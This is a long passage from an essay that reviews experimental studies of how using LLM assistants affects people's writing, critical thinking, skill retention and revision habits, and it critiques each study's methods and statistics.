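Writing a report involves more than a series of yes-or-no decisions. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) used a task closer to the manager's. They asked 393 people to imagine sitting on a city council. A company had contaminated the local water and offered to address the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants wrote an essay explaining whether they would accept, using seven documents that varied in relevance and reliability. These included a leaked estimate of the cleanup costs, a campaign group's pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder on his 90th birthday.

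Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use a chatbot loaded with all the documents for the first third of that time, some for the final third, some throughout and some not at all. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on how trustworthy a source was. They lost a point for each fabrication, writing error or repeated argument. A language model scored the essays. One of the researchers checked its scoring on a sample of 100 participants and found reasonably good agreement.

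| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Gain from extra time | Recall of documents after 30 minutes (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third only | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 | 2.03 |
| Final third only | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 | 2.56 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 | 2.99 |

With 10 minutes, the two groups that had the chatbot from the start did best. Both scored significantly higher than the group with late access, but neither scored significantly higher than the group with no chatbot. The late-access group got the chatbot too late for it to be much use, and 38% of them described making little or no use of it.

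With 30 minutes, the order reversed, but no two groups differed significantly in their essay scores. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that people given half an hour write worse essays with early access than with none. It does establish that the effect of access timing depended on how long people had (interaction p < 0.001). On the recall test, people who had the chatbot throughout the 30 minutes remembered significantly less of the documents than people without it.

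Combining the groups gives a rough check on the reversal. After 30 minutes, people who started alone scored about 1.2 points more on average than people who started with the chatbot. That is nearly three times the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), so the gap is probably real. But this comparison was chosen after the results were known, so it is weaker evidence than one the researchers had planned.

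### Why extra time helped people who began alone

Both groups had 20 minutes without the chatbot, the early-access group after using it and the late-access group before. They also had equal time with it, so the amount of help can't explain why the extra time raised one group's score by 0.71 and the other's by 3.91.

Zhi and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's answers anchored people's later thinking. To test this, they counted the valid arguments in each essay that had not appeared in the chatbot's replies. With 30 minutes instead of 10, that number rose by 1.80 for people with late access to the chatbot and 2.10 for people with no access, but by only 0.28 for people with early access and 0.07 for people with continuous access.

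This measure exaggerates the contrast because people without a chatbot couldn't overlap with one, and the longer people used it, the more likely it was to mention something they had already thought of. However, the total number of valid arguments shows a similar pattern, rising by more than two for each group that started alone and by about one for each group that started with the chatbot.

A simpler explanation than anchoring may be that people with the chatbot read less. During the longer task, people with continuous access opened an average of 2.42 documents while writing, compared with 3.63 for those without access. They may have thought a summary was enough and so never found the arguments it left out. That would also explain why they remembered less. Likewise, even if the manager had no attachment to the structure of the assistant's summary, she might overlook the uncounted enquiries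 from one district because the summary gave her no reason to open the spreadsheet.

Only 12% to 14% of the participants who had 30 minutes and started with the chatbot pasted any of its text into their essays. Most used it to summarise documents or check facts. In the group with continuous access, the chatbot's replies contained an average of 6.73 valid arguments, while the essays contained 4.42. Many of those people would have scored higher if they had used more of what the chatbot gave them. The study therefore did not directly test complete drafts, and a well-prompted draft might have scored higher than any of the groups.

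Late access did not raise scores after 30 minutes either (5.77, against 5.76 with no chatbot), but it did make essays less one-sided. The average gap between the number of arguments for and against the company's offer was 3.42 with late access and 4.41 with no chatbot, although both groups made about the same number of arguments in total. Eight people who had argued only against the offer added an average of about two arguments in its favour after the chatbot became available. One of them asked the chatbot whether the city should accept, and used a point from the reply, that a deal would bring immediate financial relief.

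### Coming up with ideas

Starting alone also seems to help people keep their ideas distinct from the AI's. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people for points supporting a health claim, for example that urine doesn't soothe a jellyfish sting. Half could use GPT-4 from the beginning, while the others first had to write at least three ideas of their own. The ideas of people who started with the AI shared more vocabulary with its suggestions, scoring 0.90 for similarity against 0.65 for those who started alone. They also felt less ownership of the result (3.97 against 4.99 on a seven-point scale).

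Part of the difference in similarity came from the experiment's design, because people who have to write three ideas before seeing the AI's will have some that don't come from it. The other results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. People who started alone submitted more ideas (an average of 5.6 against 3.9), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also spent about two minutes longer on the task. Each person's ideas were about equally varied in both groups, and the study didn't measure their quality.

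Qin and colleagues did find that people who started with the AI rated their own creativity lower after the task than before it, while the ratings of people who started alone barely changed. One participant said that the AI produced ideas so quickly that there seemed to be no point in putting in the thought. That comment fits the worry about speed, but the experiment varied only when people could use the AI, not how fast it responded.

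### Making an AI draft sound like oneself

People who start with a complete AI draft can still try to make it their own. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 81 people writing pieces in which a personal voice matters, such as wedding vows, apologies and condolence letters. For four pieces, participants listed the details they wanted to include, received an AI draft of about 150 words and edited it for at least two minutes. They wrote two other pieces without AI.

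The researchers used software that places texts with a similar style close together. Editing moved the drafts about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much the texts vary) towards each person's unaided writing and about 0.4 away from typical AI text. It also brought the text closer to the editor's own style than to other people's. But the edited text remained much closer to AI writing than to the same person's unaided writing, with a gap of 1.4 standard deviations. These figures aren't all on the same scale, so readers can't use them to calculate what fraction of the distance people covered.

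The writers didn't seem to notice the gap, or didn't mind it. They said their edited drafts represented their style just as well as the pieces they had written alone. Their ratings agreed only weakly with the software's (a correlation of 0.24), and it isn't clear which to trust. The software may have detected habits of punctuation and phrasing that nobody cares about. It also had to compare different kinds of writing, such as an edited apology and unaided wedding vows, so it probably underestimated how well the edits captured a person's style.

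When asked how they would prefer to do this kind of writing in future, 58 of the 81 participants chose editing an AI draft, 20 chose writing alone and three chose using the AI's text unchanged. The study gives little reason to think that preferring to edit is a mistake. Participants reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts, so many of them were checking more than style. However, the letters contained invented details and nobody sent them. With a real letter, a grieving friend who knows the writer well might notice problems the writer missed.

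Jo and Raghavan found that editing can remove similarities in wording while leaving similarities in content. In their story experiment, the AI's first drafts shared a lot of vocabulary, but nearly all of that effect had disappeared by the time people had revised and submitted their stories. On most measures of similarity in meaning, though, texts written with AI still resembled one another more than texts written without it, both in the stories and in the later product pitches.

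It is less clear that people edit an AI draft more lightly than another person's. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people revising scientific abstracts changed about 63 fewer characters (only about ten words) in AI-written abstracts than in human-written ones. But those with doctorates edited the AI-written abstracts more. Perhaps they had a firmer idea of what an abstract should say and were less willing to accept the one they were given.

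### Suggestions while writing

With many writing tools, it is hard to say who starts, because the person types a few words and the AI offers to continue. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied one such assistant, based on GPT-3. People wrote about whether social media is good for society, and when they paused for about two seconds, the assistant suggested the next piece of text. The researchers had set it to favour one side of the debate, which made its influence easier to see.

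The researchers interviewed 19 people immediately after their writing sessions, while replaying the sessions on screen. Many said that suggestions often arrived while they were still working out what to say, so they were reviewing text before they had finished planning. One participant said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

Writers then tended to accept a suggestion if they broadly agreed with it, even if it wasn't what they had planned to write. They usually kept its main point but shortened it, replaced some words or added an example from their own lives. One participant who had planned to write about the benefits of social media accepted several criticisms of it because they "weren't wrong". People felt in control throughout because they could reject or change anything, but they could only judge the ideas the assistant offered. Even a rejected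 suggestion could influence the writing, as some writers argued against it instead of returning to their own point.

The researchers also analysed 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment with a similar assistant. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the topic would appear in the essay by about four, and the odds that it would appear in text people typed themselves by 1.65. If 20% of people would otherwise have mentioned loneliness, about 50% would mention it after seeing a suggestion, and 29% would do so in their own words.

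Those figures probably overstate the assistant's influence. Its suggestions followed from what people had already typed, so somebody writing about loneliness would see more suggestions about it. Comparing the two versions of the assistant largely avoids this problem. People with the critical version wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while people with the favourable version wrote more about global connections. So the assistant did influence what people wrote about, although one without a set opinion would presumably have pushed them less consistently in any direction.

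On average, people took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people writing alone. Suggestions were on screen for nearly two minutes of a roughly four-minute session, so much of the effort saved on typing seems to have gone into reading them and deciding whether to use them. Suggestions from newer models might take less thought to accept, but people would still have to read them.

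### The case for letting the AI start

Still, there are good reasons to begin with an AI draft, the most obvious being time. Zhi and colleagues' results suggest that if the manager has only ten minutes before a meeting, the worst plan is to struggle alone for seven and then turn to the assistant. Participants in Baumler and colleagues' study found writing alone slightly more demanding and time-consuming than editing. If the task is routine and she can check the result, getting more of her own ideas into the text may not be worth an extra hour.

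A draft also helps people who don't know how to begin. One writer whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed said they wouldn't have thought of misinformation and hate speech without the suggestions, which helped to "kickstart" their thinking. The same influence looks worrying when it displaces a writer's own plan, but it can clearly help someone who has no plan, and so can being anchored to a sensible structure.

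*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that substantial AI help with writing can improve quality but reduce people's satisfaction and sense of ownership, while minor help makes little difference. But an experiment with advertisements suggests that a complete draft isn't always the most useful kind of help. In *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, Chen and Chan (2024) asked experts and non-experts to write advertisements and measured quality by the clicks each advertisement got on social media. Some participants had the AI write the advertisement, some wrote their own and got feedback from the AI, and some worked alone.

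Non-experts improved enough to close the gap with experts when the AI gave feedback on their work, but they did not benefit significantly when it wrote the advertisement. Experts did worse with an AI-written advertisement than alone. According to *Harnessing Abundance* (2026), the AI's drafts drew experts towards generic solutions. Anchoring on a draft does harm only when the person could have reached something better by moving further from it. The experiment used an early model, and a current one might write a better advertisement than most experts, in which case staying close to its draft would help them.

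The argument for AI-first drafting is plausible for people writing in a second language, but these experiments offer little evidence either way. Zhi and colleagues, for example, recruited only people fluent in English. Someone who knows exactly what to say but struggles with the wording could give the assistant a list of points, as Baumler and colleagues' participants did, and lose little of their own thinking. But they might have more trouble judging whether the draft had the right tone, and so rely more on its phrasing.

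Writing first may not preserve the writer's voice, either. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared people's revisions of essays with an AI's revisions. The AI's versions used more analytical language and removed the first-person voice. If the manager writes her own report and then asks the assistant to "improve" it, she may get back something much like the AI draft she avoided by writing first. If she instead asks what she has missed, she can do the rewriting herself.

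She could also use the assistant at the beginning but write the report herself. *Co-Writing with AI* (2026) describes students who used AI to explore a subject and plan their work, then mostly stopped using it when they began to write. One compared it to a librarian and was comfortable using it this way because "I still have the control." The student may well have controlled the wording. But Bhat and colleagues' writers also felt in control, even as the assistant changed what they wrote about, and Zhi and colleagues' participants had mostly asked for summaries and clarifications, as they might ask a librarian.

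## Do people lose skill or persistence when AI does the work?

The manager of the housing charity presumably learned to write reports by writing some bad ones. She doesn't get that practice when an assistant writes the report for her.

Psychologists call handing mental work to an outside aid "cognitive offloading", and people did it with notebooks and calculators long before AI. It usually makes the task easier. Whether people lose skill depends on what they would have learned from the effort. Some challenges, which memory researchers call "desirable difficulties", slow people down while they study but help them remember later, such as recalling a fact instead of rereading it, or working out an answer before seeing the solution. A finished answer removes both. But other kinds of effort teach people very little. If the manager spends an hour hunting for last year's figures, she learns nothing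 about writing, and an assistant that finds them could leave her more time to think about what they mean.

People who say that AI erodes skill may mean any of three losses, and each needs a different test:

| Loss | What it would mean for the manager | What researchers need to compare |
|---|---|---|
| A drop when the AI is withdrawn | The assistant goes down one afternoon, and she writes a worse report than if she had not been using it that day | Unaided work just after using AI, and unaided work by people who never had it |
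| Less learning of something new | She uses AI for her first budget forecast and never learns how to make one | Later test results of people who learned the same material with and without AI |
| Loss of an established skill | After two years of AI drafts, she can no longer write the quarterly report she used to write well | Unaided work before and after long use, alongside similar people who didn't use AI |

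### When the AI disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a panel beside the problem. GPT-5 already had the solution, so participants could get it just by typing "answer?". The panel then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

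On those last three problems, people who had used the AI solved 57% and skipped 20%. People who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

The two groups were no longer comparable by then. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who couldn't do basic fractions, but almost anybody could pass with the AI's help. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI (26%) but only six of the 191 with it (3%), so the AI group kept nearly all its weakest members.

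That could explain most of the gap. Suppose 26% of the AI group would also have failed the rule without help. About 44 of them would then have remained among the 185 people analysed. If those 44 solved 20% of the last problems, the other 141 would have averaged about 69%, and the gap would shrink from 17 percentage points to about five.

The second experiment fixed the problem and found a gap of about that size. Liu and colleagues gave 667 people three easy problems at the start and excluded about 12% of each group based on those problems and an attention check. They also gave the group without AI a panel of worked examples, which they removed when the other group lost the AI. On the final problems, people who had used the AI solved 71%, compared with 77% for the others. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the other group skipped 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

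A third experiment used reading comprehension. Participants read two short texts and chose how the author of one would respond to the other. They answered five questions with or without AI and then three more alone. Among the 168 people analysed, those who had used the AI got 76% of the last three right, compared with 89% for the others, and skipped 8% instead of 1%. (The researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts in that time.)

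Performance dropped in all three experiments, but persistence clearly dropped in only one of the two with sound comparisons. Participants also faced no penalty for skipping questions. Someone who has clicked through five questions with help may just want to finish an online survey, and might not give up as easily on a report that her trustees are waiting for.

The people without AI had also just done 11 or 12 fraction problems by hand, one of which came up again in the final three, so the AI users may have missed a warm-up rather than lost any ability they had at the start. Liu and colleagues suggest two deeper causes. Fast answers may change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels harder, and people who never struggle may not find out what they can do. The first explanation would link the loss to speed, but the researchers didn't vary how quickly the AI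 answered. They also tested people immediately, so we don't know whether the gap would have lasted until the next day.

### People who asked for the answer

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the people with AI how they had used it. The decline was concentrated among those who had mainly asked for answers:

| Use of the AI | People | Final problems solved alone | Final problems skipped |
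|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 189 (61%) | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 (27%) | 76% | 5% |
| None, though it was available | 37 (12%) | 89% | 7% |
| No access | 277 | 77% | 7% |

Participants chose how to use the AI, and people who want the answer may differ from people who want a hint, so we can't conclude that asking for answers did the damage or that asking for hints was safe. Liu and colleagues point out that all four groups did about equally well on the three easy problems at the start. However, the 37 people who ignored the AI solved 12 percentage points more of the final problems than the people with no access, even though both groups had worked alone. Those 37 were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with, and the opening problems were too easy to show it. Likewise, the people who asked for answers may have been weaker or in more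 of a hurry.

The random assignment does allow a rough estimate of the effect of taking answers. If the AI made no difference to people who ignored it or used it for hints, the whole six-point gap came from the 61% who took answers, which implies that they lost about 10 points on average (6 ÷ 0.61). Taking answers may well have done most of the harm, although this estimate would be too low if hints helped people and too high if hints hurt them.

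In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. But the people who asked may have been slower to begin with, so the AI help may not have caused the difference.

### Learning a new tool or a new topic

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied people learning something new, rather than using knowledge most adults already have, such as fractions. Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Participants had up to 35 minutes and were told to work as fast as possible. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write a complete, correct solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

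The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The AI group didn't finish detectably sooner, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions. The quiz gap was largest on debugging, perhaps because the programmers without AI had run into and fixed more errors. This is worrying because people need debugging skills to find mistakes in AI code. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers fixed far more of the silent defects than beginners did.

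Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six patterns:

| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
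| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI find or fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as programmers without AI, while the 12 in the last three averaged about 33%. The first row is the most interesting for people who work from drafts, because those programmers also started with a finished product and then worked to understand it. But there were only two of them, and they may just have been good programmers. The people in the last row sent many prompts and learned the least, which is another reason not to treat re-prompting as a sign of thought.

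In a much larger trial in school mathematics, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) compared a plain GPT-4 chatbot, a version designed as a tutor, and study without AI (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*). Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, and those without AI used their textbooks and notes, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

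KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI. Students with the tutor, which gave hints and held back the answer, solved 127% more. Judged by practice alone, both chatbots would have seemed very successful, but students with the plain chatbot then scored 17% lower on a test than students without AI, while those with the tutor did about as well as students without AI.

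### Weeks and years later

In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) gave 120 business students at a Brazilian university two weeks to prepare a talk on a topic in AI, and randomly assigned half to study with ChatGPT and half without. In a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group averaged 57.5% and the other group 68.5%.

The ChatGPT group also reported studying for an average of 3.2 hours, compared with 5.8 for the others. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap fell from 11 percentage points to 6.5, so people who studied with AI may have remembered less partly because they studied for less time. That part of the gap is still a loss for students, but it doesn't show that an hour of study with AI teaches less than an hour without it.

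There are other reasons for caution. Only 85 of the 120 students took the test. Barcaui didn't test anyone straight after the talks, so we can't tell whether the ChatGPT group forgot faster or had learned less to begin with. Each student prepared one topic but the test covered all of them, so many questions may have concerned material students knew mainly from classmates' talks. Barcaui also didn't monitor whether the other group avoided AI. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about a quarter to a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. If the same happened in Barcaui's study, the effect of ChatGPT may have been larger than he measured.

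In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) tracked several years of work on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require dragging points on the screen. In the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. Ten-year-olds showed no detectable change.

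The researchers then found that, on supervised placement tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to a graph problem over the same period. If 60% of students would once have answered correctly, about 53% would now. The true fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

Rismanchian and colleagues argue that this reversal is hard to explain without AI. It is good evidence that students use AI on unsupervised tests, but weaker evidence that studying with AI caused the fall on supervised ones. If students had become worse at reading long questions for some other reason, their scores would also have fallen more on word problems than on graph problems, and they could still have used chatbots on unsupervised tests. The data also don't show which students used AI.

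### Trials in which people learned more

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite in a trial closer to ordinary drafting. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Students in randomly chosen sessions could use AI (about 70% did), and they scored about 7 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards than the other students, who averaged 56%. A week later, they scored about 4 points higher.

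A week later, the students wrote a second essay on the subject without AI. Graders rated the essays of students who had previously been allowed AI about a quarter of a standard deviation higher, enough to move an average student to roughly the 59th percentile. Both results from the second week fall just short of statistical significance, but they point towards a gain and don't suggest a large loss.

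Time may explain much of the disagreement with Barcaui. The Middlebury students had little else to do for 35 minutes, and both groups used nearly all of that time. Those with AI spent less of it writing and more reading and searching. The students also knew that a test was coming and earned lottery tickets for correct answers, so they had a reason to learn as well as to finish. Contractor and Reyes caution that AI might not increase learning in ordinary coursework, where students can spend the time they save elsewhere.

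The researchers also compared students by how they used the AI. Students who had it write for them produced first essays rated 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. A week later, when they wrote alone, they had no advantage. This fits the worry about finished drafts well, but the group was only about six people, or 9% of the AI users. The result also isn't evidence that these students became worse writers, because their second essays weren't detectably worse than those of students who never had AI.

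The better evidence comes from experiments that steered learners towards one way of using the same tool. Contractor and Reyes list six, and in four, steering people away from having the AI do the work raised later test scores. They also pooled 14 other randomized trials of AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations on unaided tests. That average is weak evidence about the effect of a standard chatbot, since many trials in this field used systems built to teach.

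A trial with about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota also found that the benefit of using AI could last after students stopped using it. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, some students used AI to summarise legal materials, which improved that work by 50% to 70%. Everyone then analysed a client's problem without AI, and the students who had used it earlier still did better. They may have reasoned better or just had a better summary in mind. TaxProf Blog more cautiously says that early use of AI didn't interfere with later comprehension.

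At the end, all the students revised their memos with AI. Weak memos often improved, but some of the strong ones got worse. Part of that pattern would appear even if the AI did nothing useful, because unusually good or bad work tends to be followed by more average work. Strong writers may also have accepted changes they should have rejected.

### From fractions and code to drafting

Studies of fractions and code are weak evidence about drafting. A fraction problem has one right answer, and once the AI supplies it, the user has nothing left to do. A draft still needs checking and often rewriting, which gives the user some practice. Shen and Tamkin's programmers were also learning something new, whereas the manager has written quarterly reports for years. Their results apply better to a trainee who uses AI to draft a type of document she has never written herself, and who may produce a good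 one every week without learning what makes it good.

The best-known study of writing, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), is also the hardest to interpret. Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the electrical brain activity of people writing essays. According to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on AI use, ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity (coordination between parts of the brain). They also felt the least ownership of their essays, had trouble recalling what they had written, and showed some lingering effects when they later wrote without help. The researchers called this "cognitive debt".

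The study can't support the popular claim that ChatGPT harms the brain. We'd expect people who do less of the work to show less brain activity and to remember less of text they didn't compose, so weaker connectivity while they use ChatGPT isn't a sign of damage. Lingering effects would be more serious, but *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 of the 54 participants were left in the session that tested for them. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) also argue in a commentary that some of the results should be interpreted more conservatively.

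Other writing experiments have mostly found that AI helps people while they use it, but that they do about as well without it afterward as they would have anyway. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes a 2025 trial in which ChatGPT helped people write better essays but made no detectable difference to how much they learned or could apply elsewhere. The 117 participants did monitor their own work less when they had ChatGPT. Shen and Tamkin cite another study, by Wu and colleagues, on everyday office writing such as performance reviews and welcome emails. AI improved the writing, but the improvement didn't carry over to the next task that people did alone.

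Patent lawyers are the closest comparison to a professional who drafts for a living. In *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, Autor registered a trial of a specialised assistant for drafting and critiquing patent claims, with training in how to use it. Contractor and Reyes report that senior lawyers later did better when working without the assistant, while junior lawyers did not. Perhaps the seniors knew enough to see why a suggestion was good and remember it. If that's right, less experienced people learn less from AI drafts even though they have more to learn, but the juniors didn't clearly lose any skill.

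None of these experiments followed people's unaided writing for months, and longer classroom studies measured other things. Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026), in *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, recorded how helpful 283 Estonian students found AI feedback on their essays over a semester. *Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing* (2026) reports that AI use had no detectable effect on essay marks over three years of an introductory computing course, after adjusting for students' earlier marks. But those students could use AI on the marked essays, mostly used it for grammar and style, and were already scoring close to full marks. Neither study shows how well students would write, or revise a flawed draft, on their own.

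There is even less evidence that people lose skills they already have. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study suggesting that doctors who perform colonoscopies may lose skill after they get used to AI, but the study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. Neither a 15-minute experiment nor a semester-long study can settle the question for writing. Researchers would need to have experienced writers who use AI produce an occasional report without it over a year or two, and compare them with similar writers who had never adopted it.

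They would also need to decide which skills to test. Getting slower at writing an opening paragraph may not matter much while the manager has an assistant to do it, but getting worse at noticing a wrong total or a missing district matters every time she uses one. They could test for that second loss by planting errors, but the experiments on skill have barely begun to measure it.

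## When do people keep revising an AI draft?

People who ask an assistant for a complete draft may still revise it. In Jo and Raghavan's two trials, nearly everyone with an assistant asked for a full draft, yet the texts they handed in differed from one another far more than the drafts did. This is the strongest evidence against a general decline in revision, although many of those texts were still mostly the AI's wording.

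### Stories and product pitches

In the first trial, 200 people had up to five minutes to outline their stories without AI before writing them. In the second, 400 people wrote short pitches for a digital camera. In each trial, half wrote alone and half had to use a chat assistant at least once. Of those with the assistant, 91% of the story writers and 83% of the pitch writers asked for at least one full draft.

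Drafts that an assistant writes for different people tend to resemble one another. Many of the story drafts, for instance, began with the narrator waking up somewhere. The first drafts were on average 43% more alike than the final texts on measures of meaning and style, so the writers did not simply accept them. Story writers with the assistant also spent nearly as long writing as those without it (18.6 minutes compared with 20.6).

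The final texts still resembled one another more than texts written alone, and Jo and Raghavan calculate how much of the drafts' extra similarity survived:

share surviving = (final texts − texts written alone) ÷ (first AI drafts − texts written alone)

Each term is the average similarity within that group. If texts written alone scored 0.20, first drafts 0.40 and final texts 0.25, a quarter of the extra similarity would have survived. The researchers had told half of the participants that their bonus would depend on originality, and the other half that it would depend on technical quality, such as clear organisation. On one widely used measure, the share surviving was:

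| Trial | Reward for originality | Reward for technical quality |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 20% | 32% |
| Pitches | 19% | 68% |

The margins of error are about 20 points either way, so only the pitches show a clear difference.

These figures measure the variety within a group, not how much any one person revised. Most people kept either a lot of the AI's wording or very little, so much of the variety may have come from people who dropped the draft altogether. Even with a reward for originality, the median pitch writer took 67% of their wording from the AI, compared with 87% with a reward for technical quality.

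Jo and Raghavan had publicly registered only some of their tests before collecting the data, so the other results are more tentative:

| Finding | Planned in advance? | Stories | Pitches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final texts were more alike with AI than without | Yes | 9 of 14 tests | 10 of 14 tests |
| Among people with AI, a reward for originality made texts more varied | Yes | 0 of 7 tests | 6 of 7 tests |
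| Final texts were more varied than the first AI drafts | No | Yes | Yes |
| A reward for originality went with lower adoption | No | Yes | Yes |

The tests use overlapping measures of the same texts, so they aren't separate pieces of evidence. But the planned results do support the conclusions that people's revisions did not remove all of the AI's influence and that, at least for pitches, the reward affected how much of it remained.

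### What a reward can and can't do

The two rewards came with different scenarios. In the story trial, people in the originality group imagined entering a competition with thousands of entries, in which only the most original would win a bonus. Those in the technical group imagined an assignment for a writing class, in which everyone who met the standard could earn the bonus. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of money from the effect of competition or of being told to be original. The researchers later paid everyone the same bonus, but participants didn't know about this while they were writing. The trials had no group without a reward, so they don't show that offering a reward makes people revise more than they would without one.

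Keeping most of the AI draft was not necessarily a mistake. A language model graded the texts for technical quality and gave higher scores to those written with AI than to those written alone. People who expected a bonus for a clear, complete pitch had good reason to keep most of a draft that already met those criteria.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, explain how people can rely on AI too much even when they know exactly how good it is. In their model, a person accepts the AI's answer if:

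AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − effort ÷ (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

Suppose the housing charity manager would get a figure right 85% of the time and the assistant 80% of the time. If she values the effort of working it out herself at £1, and the reward for a right figure and the penalty for a wrong one add up to £10, she will accept the assistant's answer as long as it is right at least 75% of the time. She therefore accepts it, although her own answer would be more likely to be right. If the reward and penalty add up to £100, the threshold rises to 84%, and she does the work herself.

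In an experiment on bonuses for independent work, 180 people had five minutes to identify objects in up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they could accept an AI's suggestion or choose an answer themselves. Without a bonus, participants accepted the suggestion 50.5% of the time. Offering a bonus for correct independent answers on every image reduced that to 13.0%, and offering it only on images where the AI's confidence was low reduced it to 19.9%.

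Despite these large changes in behaviour, accuracy hardly changed. It was 64.3% without a bonus, 63.2% with a bonus on every image and 65.3% with the targeted bonus. Holstein and colleagues report both differences as statistically significant, but differences of about one percentage point between groups of 60 people could easily be due to chance. Some participants admitted that when they already agreed with the AI, they chose to "solve" the image just to collect the bonus. With a bonus on every image, people chose to answer alone and then gave the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% without a bonus, though some of them may have reached that answer independently. Paying people to revise drafts could easily cause the same problem. If the trustees paid the manager for every sentence she changed, she could swap a few synonyms and leave the wrong total uncorrected.

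High stakes don't guarantee revision either. Jo and Raghavan suggest that university applicants have a strong reason to make their essays distinctive. But according to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), most applicants in the 2025 admissions cycle submitted at least one mainly AI-generated essay, despite an explicit ban. These applicants were less likely to get in than comparable applicants who didn't use AI. In a separate experiment, admissions officers could often recognise AI writing, and gave lower ratings to essays they believed AI had written.

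The applicants may not have known about this penalty. They may also have thought, perhaps correctly, that the AI's essay was better than one they would have written, since essay quality improved after ChatGPT became available. And an essay can be mainly AI-generated even after an applicant has spent hours on it. But the result suggests that a large reward encourages people to revise only if they believe revising will help them win it.

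### Experienced users kept more

In Jo and Raghavan's trials, people with more experience of using AI for writing kept more of its text. On a scale from 0 to 4, heavy adopters (those at or above the median) rated their familiarity with AI writing at 1.84 in the story trial and 2.14 in the pitch trial, compared with 1.26 and 1.68 for light adopters. In the pitch trial, both groups were about equally familiar with AI in general, so experience with AI writing in particular seems to matter.

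Experienced users also sent more prompts and spent more time with the assistant, often asking it to change part of a story. But heavy adopters' stories were more alike than stories written without AI, while light adopters' stories showed no clear difference in variety.

More effort on prompts didn't reliably produce more variety. Story writers rewarded for originality spent up to 50% more time on their prompts than those rewarded for technical quality, but their stories weren't clearly more varied. Pitch writers rewarded for originality put barely any more effort into prompting, yet their texts became clearly more varied. Jo and Raghavan infer that much of this gain came from people's own edits.

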